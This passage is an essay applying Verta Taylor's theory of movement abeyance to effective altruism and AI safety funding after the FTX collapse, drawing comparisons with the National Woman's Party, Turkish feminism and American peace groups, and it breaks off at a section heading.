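# Abeyance structures and the survival of AI safety work in effective altruism after FTX

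## What abeyance means and what happened to effective altruism in 2022

In the sociology of social movements, abeyance is a period in which a movement shrinks but survives in an unreceptive political climate. The organization or network that sustains the movement's people, aims and culture through such a period is its abeyance structure. The American sociologist Verta Taylor brought the term "abeyance" into the study of movements in a 1989 article on the US women's movement. Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, still describe it as a "holding pattern". They write that abeyance implies decline from an earlier peak, but that a movement that declines does not necessarily disappear.

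Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good with money and careers. In November 2022 it lost one of its largest backers when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, and a jury later found that the movement's most famous donor had committed fraud. By then the movement was an important source of money for AI safety work, which includes research, policy work and training to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. That work continued after the collapse. A small core of effective altruist institutions may have sustained it, as Taylor's theory would suggest, or it may have continued for quite different reasons. Hardly anyone has applied the theory to effective altruism, so much of the connection drawn here is inference.

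### The puzzle of movements that come back

Taylor found many ties between the feminism of the 1960s and the women's suffrage campaign of 1900 to 1920. Most of the literature had missed these ties, and scholars tended to treat the later movement as new. *Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009), a French dictionary entry on the idea, recounts Taylor's complaint that specialists believed in an "immaculate conception" of the movements of the 1960s. If some of the same people and demands appeared on both sides of a forty-year gap, somebody must have sustained them in between, and Taylor wanted to know who had done so and how.

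Taylor took the word "abeyance" from Ephraim Mizruchi, who had used it in *Regulating Society* (1983) to mean nearly the opposite. His subject was social control, or how societies contain marginal and dissident people so that the existing order survives. In an essay on bohemia, he gives the examples of monasteries and beguinages, communities in which lay women lived a religious life together. Church and town authorities saw that such places could bring surplus men and women under control, though the people who entered had their own reasons, which did not include taming their dissent. Taylor kept the idea of a holding place, but in her version it preserves protest until protest is possible again.

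The two versions can be reconciled. An institution that gives a dissident a routine and a livelihood takes that person out of active dissent for now, but also keeps them available for later. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

In Taylor's account, as Johsua sets it out, a movement builds a mass base and gains some influence, but then the political climate turns, supporters leave, and the most active members are left isolated. If those members have too little room to use their skills in ordinary, routine activity, alternative structures may emerge and give them refuge. These structures discourage escalating confrontation and keep the activists from scattering, which could end the movement. They also preserve the activists' network, their range of goals and tactics, and their shared identity. Taylor also listed five features that help an organization do this, including long-serving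 members and centralization.

Johsua also points out that the definition is ambiguous. The abeyance structure could be the movement's own organization in a reduced state, or it could be the other places where members go in the meantime. Her example is the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire, a French Trotskyist party that grew quickly in 1968 and lost much of its base in the 1980s. A small group of loyal members kept the party's offices and printing press running. Many militants also moved their effort into trade unions and campaigning associations, which seemed more useful at the time and kept some of the party's ideas and people active until its fortunes improved in 1995. Only the party was an abeyance structure on the narrow reading, but the wide reading includes the unions. For effective altruism, the narrow reading covers the bodies that carry its name, and the wide one also includes any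 laboratory, institute or government office where its members found work.

### Four ways a hostile period can end

Abeyance is one possible outcome for a movement in a hostile period, a time when support, recruits or reputation fall sharply. The movement can also die. Established institutions can absorb it, so that governments, firms or universities take over its work and people and the movement itself fades. Or an offshoot with its own name, recruits and donors can replace it. The table lists the expected signs of each outcome, which follow from the definitions and are not Taylor's.

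| Outcome | Membership | Money | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abeyance | Falls, but long-standing members stay and still see themselves as one movement | Falls; a few loyal donors cover a minimum | Fewer of them; the survivors keep the old aims |
| Death | Members leave and do not regroup | Runs out | Close without successors |
| Absorption | Members take posts in established institutions and stop identifying with the movement | Comes from the ordinary budgets of those institutions | Close, or become contractors and service providers |
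| Replacement by an offshoot | Recruits join the offshoot and feel little tie to the parent | Donors shift to the offshoot | New ones grow while the parent's shrink |

A movement's death is easy to recognize, but abeyance and absorption are much harder to tell apart while they are happening, because in both, activists take ordinary jobs and the movement goes quiet. The French militants in their unions would have looked absorbed in 1988. They differed from absorbed activists because they also kept their party going and were still there when protest revived.

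Researchers look for abeyance structures after a movement revives. Other movements may have had a devoted core that did everything right and still never recovered, but few people would write about them. So if a core survives and the movement later revives, that is weak evidence that the core caused the revival. Researchers also have to consider what else changed in between.

### Effective altruism before the collapse

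Effective altruism began around Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord set up Giving What We Can in 2009 for people willing to commit a substantial share of their income to effective charities. In its first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. In February 2011 the philosopher William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on similar principles. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was founded as a shared legal entity for the two projects. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill traces the movement's name to the CEA's founding and to a vote among seventeen people on 3 December 2011.

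Global poverty was the main cause at first, alongside animal welfare. The third large cause was preventing catastrophes that could kill or permanently cripple humanity. It grew out of the philosophical argument that if future people count as much as people alive today, and there could be enormous numbers of them, then even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. Adherents call this view longtermism. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, lists the dangers that worried them: pathogens that do not yet exist, nuclear war, asteroids, and a powerful AI that might eliminate humans by accident or on purpose.

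Worry about advanced AI is older than effective altruism. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing about it since the early 2000s, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the case its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Effective altruism supplied donors, a career pipeline and a way to rank AI against other problems. AI safety is hard to call an "offshoot" of effective altruism because its origins were partly separate.

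The money came from a few donors. Estimates from within the movement put worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, and effective altruist spending on it at about $40 million in 2019. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but spending clearly grew. The steadiest large funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cryptocurrency donors gave irregularly and sometimes in very large amounts. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other catastrophic risks, received one such gift worth $665 million.

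Sam Bankman-Fried looked like the donor who would change the movement's scale. A New York Times story that ran in Khaleej Times describes a lunch at which Bankman-Fried, then a student, told MacAskill that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot of money and giving most of it away, which the movement calls earning to give. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then cryptocurrency, and founded FTX. By Kahn's figures, his fortune at one point exceeded $22 billion, more than three times what Moskovitz had in November 2022.

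His main vehicle for longtermist giving was the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. Its first-year plan was to give away no less than $100 million and perhaps ten times that much. By the middle of 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, half of what the whole movement had spent on AI safety in 2019. Sixty of the 76 came through "regrantors", outsiders whom the fund had given budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Those sixty averaged less than $200,000 each. Another $34 million went to effective altruism itself. Kahn found that the fund's grants included $13.9 million for CEA, so the same donor was paying for AI safety work and for the movement institutions that might have sheltered it.

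The fund's later total is less certain than most accounts suggest. Kahn gives the fund's own figure of $160 million as of 1 September 2022. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), which also draws on the fund's announcements, counts $160 million from its staff alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. The lower total is consistent with mid-year accounts, which say the fund had granted $132 million and expected to add about $25 million soon. It is safest to say that the fund committed at least $160 million in 2022, and perhaps $210 million. These totals don't show how much money reached grantees. Gamboa (2022), in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million altogether, but that figure includes causes well outside the Future Fund's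 remit.

Effective altruism qualifies as a social movement on a broad definition, but it fits less well with the one Taylor and Crossley use, which includes mounting a challenge to authorities. Effective altruists mostly donate money and change jobs. According to a literature review from the Australian National University (ANU), North American scholars have often treated disruptive tactics as the mark of a movement, but some theorists now dispute this, particularly for the women's movement, which some see as working mainly through everyday life and relationships. Effective altruism's size is a poorer fit than its tactics, because Taylor's sequence starts with a mass base, which effective altruism never had. It had a few thousand committed people and two or three very rich ones, so a single bankruptcy could affect it the way a change of political climate affects a larger movement.

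### The collapse of FTX, step by step

In early November 2022, FTX customers tried to withdraw $6 billion in 72 hours, according to DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns*, and Bankman-Fried failed to raise the billions he needed to keep the exchange running.

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. In an open letter that MacAskill also signed, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business that had been funding them. They warned that the fund would probably fail to honor many grants it had committed to. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported early that morning that it had happened the day before.

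That same Friday, 11 November, FTX filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company restructure its debts under court supervision, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive (Morris, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*, 2022). The filing covered the trading firm Alameda Research and about 130 other companies, and listed more than 100,000 creditors.

Grantees were in trouble immediately because donors often pay large grants in instalments. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* describes how the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, a charity that had counted on several years of Future Fund support, was scrambling to find other donors. Open Philanthropy said it might help groups in this position.

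Grantees also faced the possibility of having to return money they had already received. US bankruptcy law allows a company's estate to reverse, or "avoid", some payments made before the filing and share the recovered money among creditors. On 19 December 2022 FTX's new managers opened a channel for returning such payments voluntarily. Crowdfund Insider's *FTX Debtors Send Messages to Recipients of “Avoidable” Donations* reports that they then sent confidential letters to political figures and other recipients, asking for the money by 28 February 2023. *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, a notice to grantees on the movement's forum, urged them to consult a bankruptcy lawyer before returning anything and to get a written release from further claims, since otherwise they might face a second demand. A small organization could therefore lose its next instalment and, in the same winter,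 not know whether it could safely spend the last one.

A year later, Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503 in the largest known settlement within the movement, according to *EV updates*. The sum equalled everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, as DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024) reports. Prosecutors put the theft of customers' money at over $8 billion, and the sentence included forfeiture of more than $11 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. The case was still in the news more than three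 and a half years after the bankruptcy, when ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reported that an appeals court had upheld the conviction in June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

Before FTX collapsed, CEA had listed "loss of major donors" and "Major PR/reputation loss" as separate risks in its filings with the British charity regulator. Both happened in the same week. MacAskill wrote that he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and shame at having been deceived. Moskovitz, whose money the movement now needed even more, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that either was bad.

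Some of the distrust came from within effective altruism. In the comments under the resignation letter, a former Alameda employee reported hearing that people in leadership roles had received warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Effective Ventures later commissioned a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the criminal fraud, but that leaves open how much leaders knew about his character. This distrust complicates abeyance theory. The activists Taylor studied faced hostility from outside, which can bind a small group together, whereas effective altruists had reason to doubt the people who would have to form the core.

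### The question in testable form

The claim that effective altruism served as an abeyance structure for AI safety work consists of four separate claims, each of which could be false.

1. Was there a hostile period? Money, recruits or reputation should show a sharp fall after November 2022 that lasted well beyond the first months of bad press. The fall should also have reached AI safety work, and not only the effective altruist name.
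2. Was there a core? A small set of organizations, funders and people should appear on both sides of the collapse, with the same aims and in working contact with one another.
3. Did the core carry AI safety work? Its grants, staff and training programmes should show up in the histories of the AI safety groups that survived, above all those that had lost FTX money.
4. Would the work have continued without it? This is the hardest to test, because AI itself was changing so fast. If AI companies, governments or newly alarmed members of the public would have supplied the money and people anyway, then the core may have survived and worked hard without making much difference.

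## The National Woman's Party, 1945 to the 1960s

Taylor developed her theory from one organization, the National Woman's Party. It grew out of the militant wing of the American suffrage campaign, and Alice Paul was its dominant figure. In 1917 its members picketed the White House, and some were jailed and went on hunger strike. After women won the vote in 1920, Paul drafted the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written legal equality between the sexes into the Constitution. The Party was still lobbying for it forty years later.

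Taylor and the historian Leila Rupp studied the Party's later years in *Survival in the Doldrums*. They used interviews, letters and memoirs to learn what became of the women who saw themselves as heirs of the suffrage campaign, many of whom had taken part in it. They found that a small community had carried on through a period usually thought to have had almost no feminist activism, when the "feminine mystique", the ideal of a woman fulfilled by home and family, was said to have overwhelmed whoever was left. These sources overrepresent women who stayed for decades and could supply letters and recollections. They are better evidence of how loyal members stayed than of why others left, because someone who drifted away in 1948, for example, is hard to trace.

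The climate was hostile. In Taylor's account, advocates of women's rights had little access to the political establishment, and after the war the culture favored a return to "normal family life". The popular 1947 book *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex*, by Ferdinand Lundberg and Marynia Farnham, described feminists as severe neurotics and blamed them for the problems of American society. Only the Party continued to call itself "feminist".

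The Party was also shrinking. It had about 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 "general" members by 1945, and 1,400 by 1952. Its list of active members fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952. On these figures, active membership fell at least as fast as general membership, dropping by about two-thirds in five years, while general membership took seven years to fall by a similar proportion. This is slight evidence against the idea that a shrinking movement loses its casual supporters and keeps a steady core. The 200 who remained were the core, but nobody could have identified them in advance from the 1947 list.

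### Five features that kept the Party going

Taylor's five features are temporality, purposive commitment, exclusiveness, centralization and culture. Johsua briefly explains how each one works, and the examples come from the Party's history.

Temporality is how long members stay. A small group whose members stay for decades is steadier than a larger one with constant turnover, because it doesn't have to keep teaching newcomers the work. Anita Pollitzer stayed for almost sixty years. According to *Officers and National Organizers I-S*, a set of Library of Congress profiles, she went to Washington to work for the Party after she graduated. In August 1920 she dined with the Tennessee legislator Harry Burn the night before he cast the vote that completed the ratification of women's suffrage. She joined the executive committee in 1921, chaired the Party from 1945 to 1949, and was its honorary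 chairman until she died in 1975. But a woman who was 25 when she picketed the White House in 1917 was 60 in 1952, so a group that does not recruit can sustain a movement for one working lifetime at most.

Purposive commitment is the strength of members' attachment to the group's beliefs, aims and methods. In a bad period, activism offers fewer of its ordinary rewards and success looks less likely. Members who joined for those rewards will leave for something better, but those who care about the aim itself have less reason to move to another cause or organization. For Party members, the aim was the Equal Rights Amendment. Pollitzer seconded the proposal to introduce it in 1923 and was still testifying for it before congressional committees years later. Taylor writes that such women experienced a degree of "alienation, marginality, and isolation" because of their lifelong commitment.

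Organizing around one aim may have had a drawback that Taylor does not list. In *The pitfalls of winning*, Faupel (2010) compared the periodicals of the Party and of the larger National American Woman Suffrage Association between 1910 and 1930. She found that single-issue organizations react faster and more sharply to changes around them than multi-issue organizations, but have more trouble sustaining collective mobilization over the long term. Her data end fifteen years before Taylor's period begins, but her findings are compatible with Taylor's. The single aim helped the Party keep 200 people after the war, but it may also have contributed to the loss of the 60,000.

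Exclusiveness means that the group narrows to a small vanguard of similar people, which is enough to sustain the structure. People who are alike and already agree need little persuading or formal organization. The Party's community was mostly white and middle or upper class, and its leaders preferred to keep it small. Taylor quotes one member who rejected mass appeals because "We are an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement".

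The fourth feature, centralization, gives a weak organization stability, coordination and technical skill, which help it stay minimally active when volunteers are scarce. Lobbying suited the party because a few experienced people could keep pressing senators without a mass membership. Pollitzer's work in Congress helped bring the amendment onto the Senate calendar for the first time in 1938. Control rested largely with Paul, even after Pollitzer succeeded her as chairman.

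Taylor uses "culture" to mean a way of seeing the world that makes sense of staying when most people have left. The Party could draw on the suffrage campaign for this. In November 1917 jailers at the Occoquan Workhouse threw Dora Lewis into her cell so hard that she hit her head on the iron bed frame, and others feared she was dead. Doris Stevens, who served three days of a sixty-day sentence that year, wrote the best-known account of the imprisonments, *Jailed for Freedom* (1920). Women who remembered these events may not have been much troubled by a book that called them neurotic.

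The Party's members could also meet at its headquarters, Belmont House, next door to Congress. According to the National Park Service, twenty-four days after the dedication ceremony, a House committee held a hearing on a bill to demolish the building. The bill failed, but Congress and the Party fought over the property for decades.

The five features fit the Party well because Taylor drew them from it. Johsua finds much the same in the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire, where friendships also made it harder to leave. Both groups survived, and without failed groups to compare them with, it is hard to know which of the five features helped them survive.

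### The disputes of 1947 and 1953

Some members did not want the Party to be a select group. In 1947 and 1953, members fought over whether to expand the membership, and the Party lost people each time. Critics complained that the national leadership would not let state branches recruit and that the Party lacked democratic procedures. A letter circulated in 1947 accused Paul of treating herself and her circle as "an elite with superabundant intellect and talents" and everyone else as "the commonfolk".

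Stevens, a leading rebel, had been a full-time organizer since 1914 and had held several senior posts, so she was as much a part of the core as Pollitzer. Her side also objected that the Party was putting international work ahead of organizing at home. Paul had founded an international arm, the World Woman's Party, in 1938, and the Alice Paul Institute's *National Woman's Party* describes Paul as instrumental in getting language on women's equality into the United Nations Charter in 1945. But the international work did not help state branches in places like Ohio or California recruit the new members they wanted.

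The dissidents tried to take over the headquarters and elect their own officers. The quarrel ended up in federal court, and on 21 November 1947 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Pollitzer's side in *National Woman's Party v. Anita Pollitzer et al*. Stevens left the Party that year and put her energy into the Lucy Stone League, another women's rights organization. Johsua's wider reading of abeyance can include people like her, who left the Party but kept working for the cause, while a count of Party members would miss them.

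In Taylor's theory, the leaders' refusal to expand looks useful because it kept the group united around its old aim. But they may also have driven out the people who wanted to rebuild the group. The sociologists Holland and Cable later criticized Taylor for giving too much weight to conditions outside an organization. They had studied a local group in Knoxville, Tennessee, that went through two cycles of abeyance and revival, and they attributed its ability to mobilize to internal factors. The same objection applies to the Party's figures, because some of the fall between 1947 and 1952 came from a hostile public and some from an internal fight, and the totals do not separate the two.

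### What the Party gave to the 1960s

Taylor traces four main connections between the Party and the feminism of the 1960s, but they are not equally important. A connection can be a cause, meaning that events would have gone differently without the Party, or it can be only continuity, meaning that the same people or symbols appear in both the Party and the later movement.

The earliest of the four is the President's Commission on the Status of Women, which John F. Kennedy convened in 1961. Taylor calls Party members' role in establishing it crucial, and Rupp and Taylor also give the movement's agitation an important role. But Esther Peterson, a former union lobbyist who ran the Women's Bureau at the Department of Labor, did more than any other official to bring the commission about. She opposed the Equal Rights Amendment and hoped that a commission would offer an alternative to it. If the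 Party's agitation mattered here, it was partly because its opponents wanted to head it off. The agitation would still be a cause of the commission, but this is very different from a core passing its goals on to a new generation.

The case that the National Woman's Party caused a later change is strongest for the word "sex" in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII banned discrimination in employment, and Kennedy's original bill had been a response to the movement against racial injustice. Representative Howard Smith of Virginia proposed adding "sex" to the title during the House debate on 8 February 1964 (Freeman, 1991, *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII*). Smith chaired the powerful Rules Committee and opposed all civil rights legislation, so many commentators have taken the amendment for a "poison pill" meant to make the bill lose its majority.

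*How the Most Important U.S. Civil Rights Law Came to Include Women* rejects that reading and credits the Party and its long campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment. Smith had supported that amendment for years, and Party members from his own state had written to ask him to add sex to the civil rights bill. A group that had dissolved in 1950 would not have had these old contacts in Congress. Whatever Smith hoped for, the House adopted his amendment to the bill, and the bill passed with it.

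Title VII might still have covered women without the Party's lobbying. Martha Griffiths, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, later said that she had planned to offer the amendment herself but held back because Smith would bring Southern votes with him. The lobbying probably did change who proposed the amendment and who voted for it.

The new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set up to enforce Title VII, did not take its ban on sex discrimination seriously. According to *Rights by Fortune or Fight?*, the commission's executive director called the clause a "fluke" that was "conceived out of wedlock", and assigned a temp to process women's claims. In October 1965 about 300 women attended a conference on the law at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *No Women Need Apply* reports that the commission's chairman, Franklin D. Roosevelt Jr., defended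 its policy of allowing separate job advertisements for men and women, and said enforcement had to be gradual. Anger at the commission led activists to found the National Organization for Women (NOW) in 1966, an effect of the clause that nobody in the Party could have planned.

Four of the ten people who signed NOW's original Statement of Purpose belonged to the Party. The Party had 1,400 members in 1952, so that is far too many to be a coincidence. The overlap shows that the network survived, but not that the Party made these women activists or kept them active. A woman who cared enough about equality to help start NOW in 1966 was the sort of person who would already have joined the only national group that called itself feminist, and she might have done the same work without it.

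NOW's choice of aims is better evidence of influence. In 1967 it endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, which the Party had kept alive for more than forty years. The decision dismayed the United Auto Workers union, which had been giving NOW free office space in Detroit. NOW lost the office and had to spend scarce money renting one in Washington. An organization would not normally give up free premises for a goal its members did not seriously support. The new movement had taken up a demand that the Party preserved through the bad years, as one would expect from Taylor's theory.

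The last connection is symbolic. Through the 1970s, feminists celebrated the movement's history at Belmont House, scholars stayed there, and lobbyists for the amendment met there. Paul, whose manner had split the Party in 1947, became a symbol of feminist commitment. The free rooms beside the Capitol helped the movement, but symbols are weak evidence of causation, since a movement that is already growing can adopt earlier figures as symbols. The Party never became large again. It stopped operating as an independent nonprofit in 2020, and the Alice Paul Institute took over its trademark.

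### Unions, civil rights and the New Left

Rupp and Taylor acknowledge that the Party was only part of the women's movement. They call the movement of the 1950s "elite-sustained" and describe it as remote from Black, labor and socialist movements and often highly conservative. Other historians start from the women in those movements and give the Party a much smaller role.

Dorothy Sue Cobble's *The Other Women's Movement* (2004) is a history of union women who pressed for fair treatment on the job in the same decades. Members of the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, for example, got clauses against discrimination into local contracts, as the Connecticut Women's Hall of Fame's *Women's Activism in Conservative Times* records. Peterson came from this movement, as did some of NOW's first resources. If feminism includes these women, it was less dormant after 1945 than Taylor's title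 for the period suggests, and the Party was only one of the groups that kept it going.

The Party's Equal Rights Amendment threatened laws in many states that limited women's working hours or kept them out of heavy jobs. Most union women regarded these laws as hard-won protection. The socialist writers Draper and Diamond complain that the Party also used Title VII against these laws. Early in 1967 one of the Party's former chairmen, acting on Paul's directives, joined a lawsuit to strike down one in Ohio. A movement's core may keep its aims intact through a hostile period and then find that much of the potential movement doesn't want them.

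Black women and the civil rights movement had an even larger part in what the Party achieved in 1964. Without the campaign against segregation, there would have been no civil rights bill for Smith to amend. While the bill was before the Senate, the Black lawyer Pauli Murray wrote a memorandum defending the amendment. She argued that Black women needed it because employers could discriminate against them by race or sex. In her speech at the Biltmore conference, published as *The Legal Implications of Women-at-Work* (Murray, 1965), she described the new policy on women's employment as an outgrowth of the "human rights revolution" of the 1960s. Feminists who had disagreed for decades about the Equal Rights Amendment could at least agree that the government should enforce an existing law. Murray, who had served with the President's Commission, became a founder of NOW.

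The tactics of the new movement also came from elsewhere. *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* (Freeman, 1979) examines where the movement's two branches got their resources and habits. NOW's founders and early activists had learned politics in parties, bureaucracies, the civil rights movement and the unions. When NOW picketed the EEOC in December 1967, it used methods that most of its members knew from civil rights and union work. The Party had picketed the White House fifty years before, but NOW's members did not need the Party to preserve the tactic for them. In Taylor's theory, the abeyance structure preserves both goals and tactics, but in this case the evidence is much stronger for the goals.

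The younger branch of the movement is even harder to connect with the Party. It took shape in the late 1960s among women from the New Left, the radical student and antiwar movement. A radical think tank in Washington lent a room and a mimeograph machine for organizing the branch's first national conference in 1968. The New Left's network of underground newspapers and conferences was more valuable, because it spread the idea to the women who might join. Freeman thinks the branch would have found it much harder to grow five years earlier or later, when such resources were scarce. NOW took years longer to reach the same size.

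These women wanted little of what the Party had preserved. They distrusted leaders and formal structure and worked in small groups. To protest the 1968 Miss America contest, they threw "instruments of female oppression" into a "freedom trash can". They wanted to be radical, which virtually ruled out anything that looked like lobbying, and lobbying was most of what the Party did. If the younger branch supplied much of the early growth, the Party's survival cannot explain that part of it.

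Freeman's general explanation competes with Taylor's. She argues that new movements tend to cluster in time because the skills, contacts and sympathizers that one movement builds up are available to others. On this view, a movement in 1968 gets most of what it needs from other movements active that year, and an old core matters mainly if it has something they lack. The Party did have a few such advantages: a drafted constitutional amendment, long familiarity with Congress, and a house next door to it. These help explain what NOW asked for and where it lobbied, but the size of the movement in 1970 owes more to the New Left and the civil rights movement.

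### Later revisions, and two quiet periods in Turkey

Other sociologists have since looked beyond Taylor's focus on formal organizations. Staggenborg (1998), in *Social movement communities and cycles of protest*, followed the women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, and argued that a movement can also last through its wider community. She counts individual sympathizers, clinics, music festivals and friendships as part of that community, but only while the people in it still share the movement's goals and try to advance them. Paul Bagguley, writing on Britain, agreed that Taylor's focus was too narrow, but he thought that formal organizations carry a movement through abeyance more efficiently and that a movement made only of informal networks may cease to exist.

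Kaftan (2020), in *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance*, tested the idea in Turkey and found two very different abeyance periods. The first ran from 1935 to about 1960. The Turkish Women's Union had won women the vote in 1934 and hosted an international feminist congress the next year, and then it dissolved. Some historians hold that the state closed it on the grounds that women already had all their rights, while another account says the members voted to disband because they had reached their goal. Some members went on to do charitable work for the ruling party. Kaftan finds no effective women's organization in Turkey during this period, only philanthropic and professional associations, some of which promoted good motherhood.

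The second period began in the 2010s, as the governing Justice and Development Party consolidated its power, and Kaftan could not say when it would end. This time many women's organizations are active, but Kaftan thinks they get little done because the political system is closed to them and they have few allies among the elite.

Kaftan does not pursue a problem that this contrast raises for the theory. In the first period Turkey had nothing like the National Woman's Party, yet its feminist movement came back. It grew slowly through left-wing groups in the 1960s and 1970s. After the military coup of 1980, women organized in small groups and joint campaigns, partly because many of the men who led the left were in prison. So a committed core may help a movement return, but a movement can also return without one. In the second period the organizations exist but lack influence, which suggests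 that a movement can keep its institutions alive without remaining effective.

The sociologists Sawyers and Meyer had asked whether the low profile of American feminism in the 1980s was a cause or an effect of the conservative climate. Kaftan also takes up this question for Turkey, and answers that the movement's low profile was both. That may well be right, since a movement that goes quiet also stops pushing back. But if so, an unreceptive climate is not simply an outside force to which a movement responds, as Taylor tends to treat it.

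### The forum post about effective altruism

On 5 March 2025 Ollie Base, under the username OllieBase, posted *An extremely brief history of the National Woman's Party* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online discussion site. He has used the name OllieRodriguez there since August 2025. Base worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), whose staff profile, *Ollie Base*, lists him as chief of staff for the events team. CEA runs the movement's conferences and would be an obvious candidate for the core, so he was not a detached observer.

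The post is a two-minute read. Base explains that he came across Taylor's 1989 article while looking for movements that went through "winters" and then revived. He published the post during a week when the forum encourages people to share unfinished drafts, and he says he has no formal background in sociology or feminism. He finds some of the analogies with effective altruism inspiring and others eerie. Nearly all the rest is quotations from Taylor.

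The passages he picked cover the hostile press, the loss of members, the complaints about Paul's elite, and the Party's eventual influence on NOW and Title VII. In a footnote, he says only that he hopes their relevance is obvious. He does not mention FTX or AI safety, say that effective altruism is in abeyance, or say which of its organizations might resemble the Party. He also does not discuss the unions, the New Left, or any other rival explanation for the revival of the 1960s.

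## American peace groups after the nuclear freeze campaign

Base's post and Taylor's article draw their lessons from one organization that lasted. Researchers seldom study organizations that closed. *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014), the last chapter of a book on a Black nationalist group, attributes this partly to a preference for successful movements, "ones that we like". Meyer and Imig, in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, recommend studying the whole set of groups that pursue a common agenda. Two surveys of American peace groups, in 1988 and 1992, came close to this while the movement was shrinking.

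The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, dates it from 1979 to 1986. In June 1982 it helped bring one of the largest protest crowds in American history to New York. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, explains the rise and fall of such campaigns mainly by what governments do. Experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public, and the public loses interest once officials seem to be managing the problem again. When the Reagan administration returned to arms control, a freeze came to seem less urgent. Pam Solo, a key member of the campaign's staff, put more weight on its internal troubles. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) lists these as including power struggles,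 poor coordination and elitism.

Peace groups in the late 1980s therefore faced indifference more than ridicule, and some of the indifference came from partial success. The Party's situation after the war was different, but both had to cope with fewer members and less money.

### Who closed between 1988 and 1992

Mary Anna Colwell, who designed the 1988 survey, started from a directory of about 7,700 peace groups. Its publisher had paid informants around the country to list every group they knew. The previous edition had 8,800 entries, so the decline had already begun. Colwell wrote to all 492 groups that reported a budget of $30,000 or more and to a random 5% of the rest (346 groups). She received replies from 272 of the larger groups and 139 of the smaller ones. The questionnaire covered their aims, structure, money, members and activities.

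In 1992 Colwell, Bond and their colleagues followed up on all 411 groups. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working for peace, and presumed that another 33 had closed because nobody could reach them by phone and the post office returned their mail. Counting both, organizational mortality (the share of groups that closed) was 22% over four years.

The movement as a whole lost more than that, because the surveys overrepresent larger groups, and only 14% of those closed, compared with 37% of smaller ones. If the same rates held across the whole directory, about 35% of American peace groups disappeared. The count has errors in both directions. It includes some groups as closed that had only moved on to another cause, but it may miss groups that were already failing in 1988 and never answered the first questionnaire. Phone calls that year found that some of the groups that had not replied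 no longer existed.

The survivors had changed too:

| | Larger groups, 1988 | Larger groups, 1992 | Smaller groups, 1988 | Smaller groups, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of members | 1,500 | 1,000 | 63 | 45 |
| Median yearly spending | $85,000 | $110,700 | $6,250 | $2,800 |
| Share with paid staff | 93% | 83% | 30% | 33% |
| Share with a governing board | 94% | 66% | 55% | 33% |

The larger groups' rise in spending is mostly inflation. Colwell and Bond estimate that $85,000 in 1988 was worth about $103,000 in 1992. The 1992 median also leaves out groups that had closed, so if the poorer ones closed first, the median would rise without any group getting richer. The same effect should have raised the smaller groups' median, but that median fell by more than half.

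Staffing held up worse than budgets did. In 1988 about a quarter of the larger groups had more than five employees, but by 1992 only a small percentage did.

The fall in governing boards is harder to interpret. About a fifth of the 1992 respondents answered only a one-page version of the questionnaire, which may have distorted some of the comparisons. But Colwell and Bond think many of the surviving groups had no board of their own because they belonged to larger bodies, such as churches and civic organizations. They describe religious institutions as the last refuge of social reform when secular groups lose public support. Johsua's wider reading of abeyance would include those churches in the abeyance structure, even though peace was only one of their concerns.

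### Why some groups lasted

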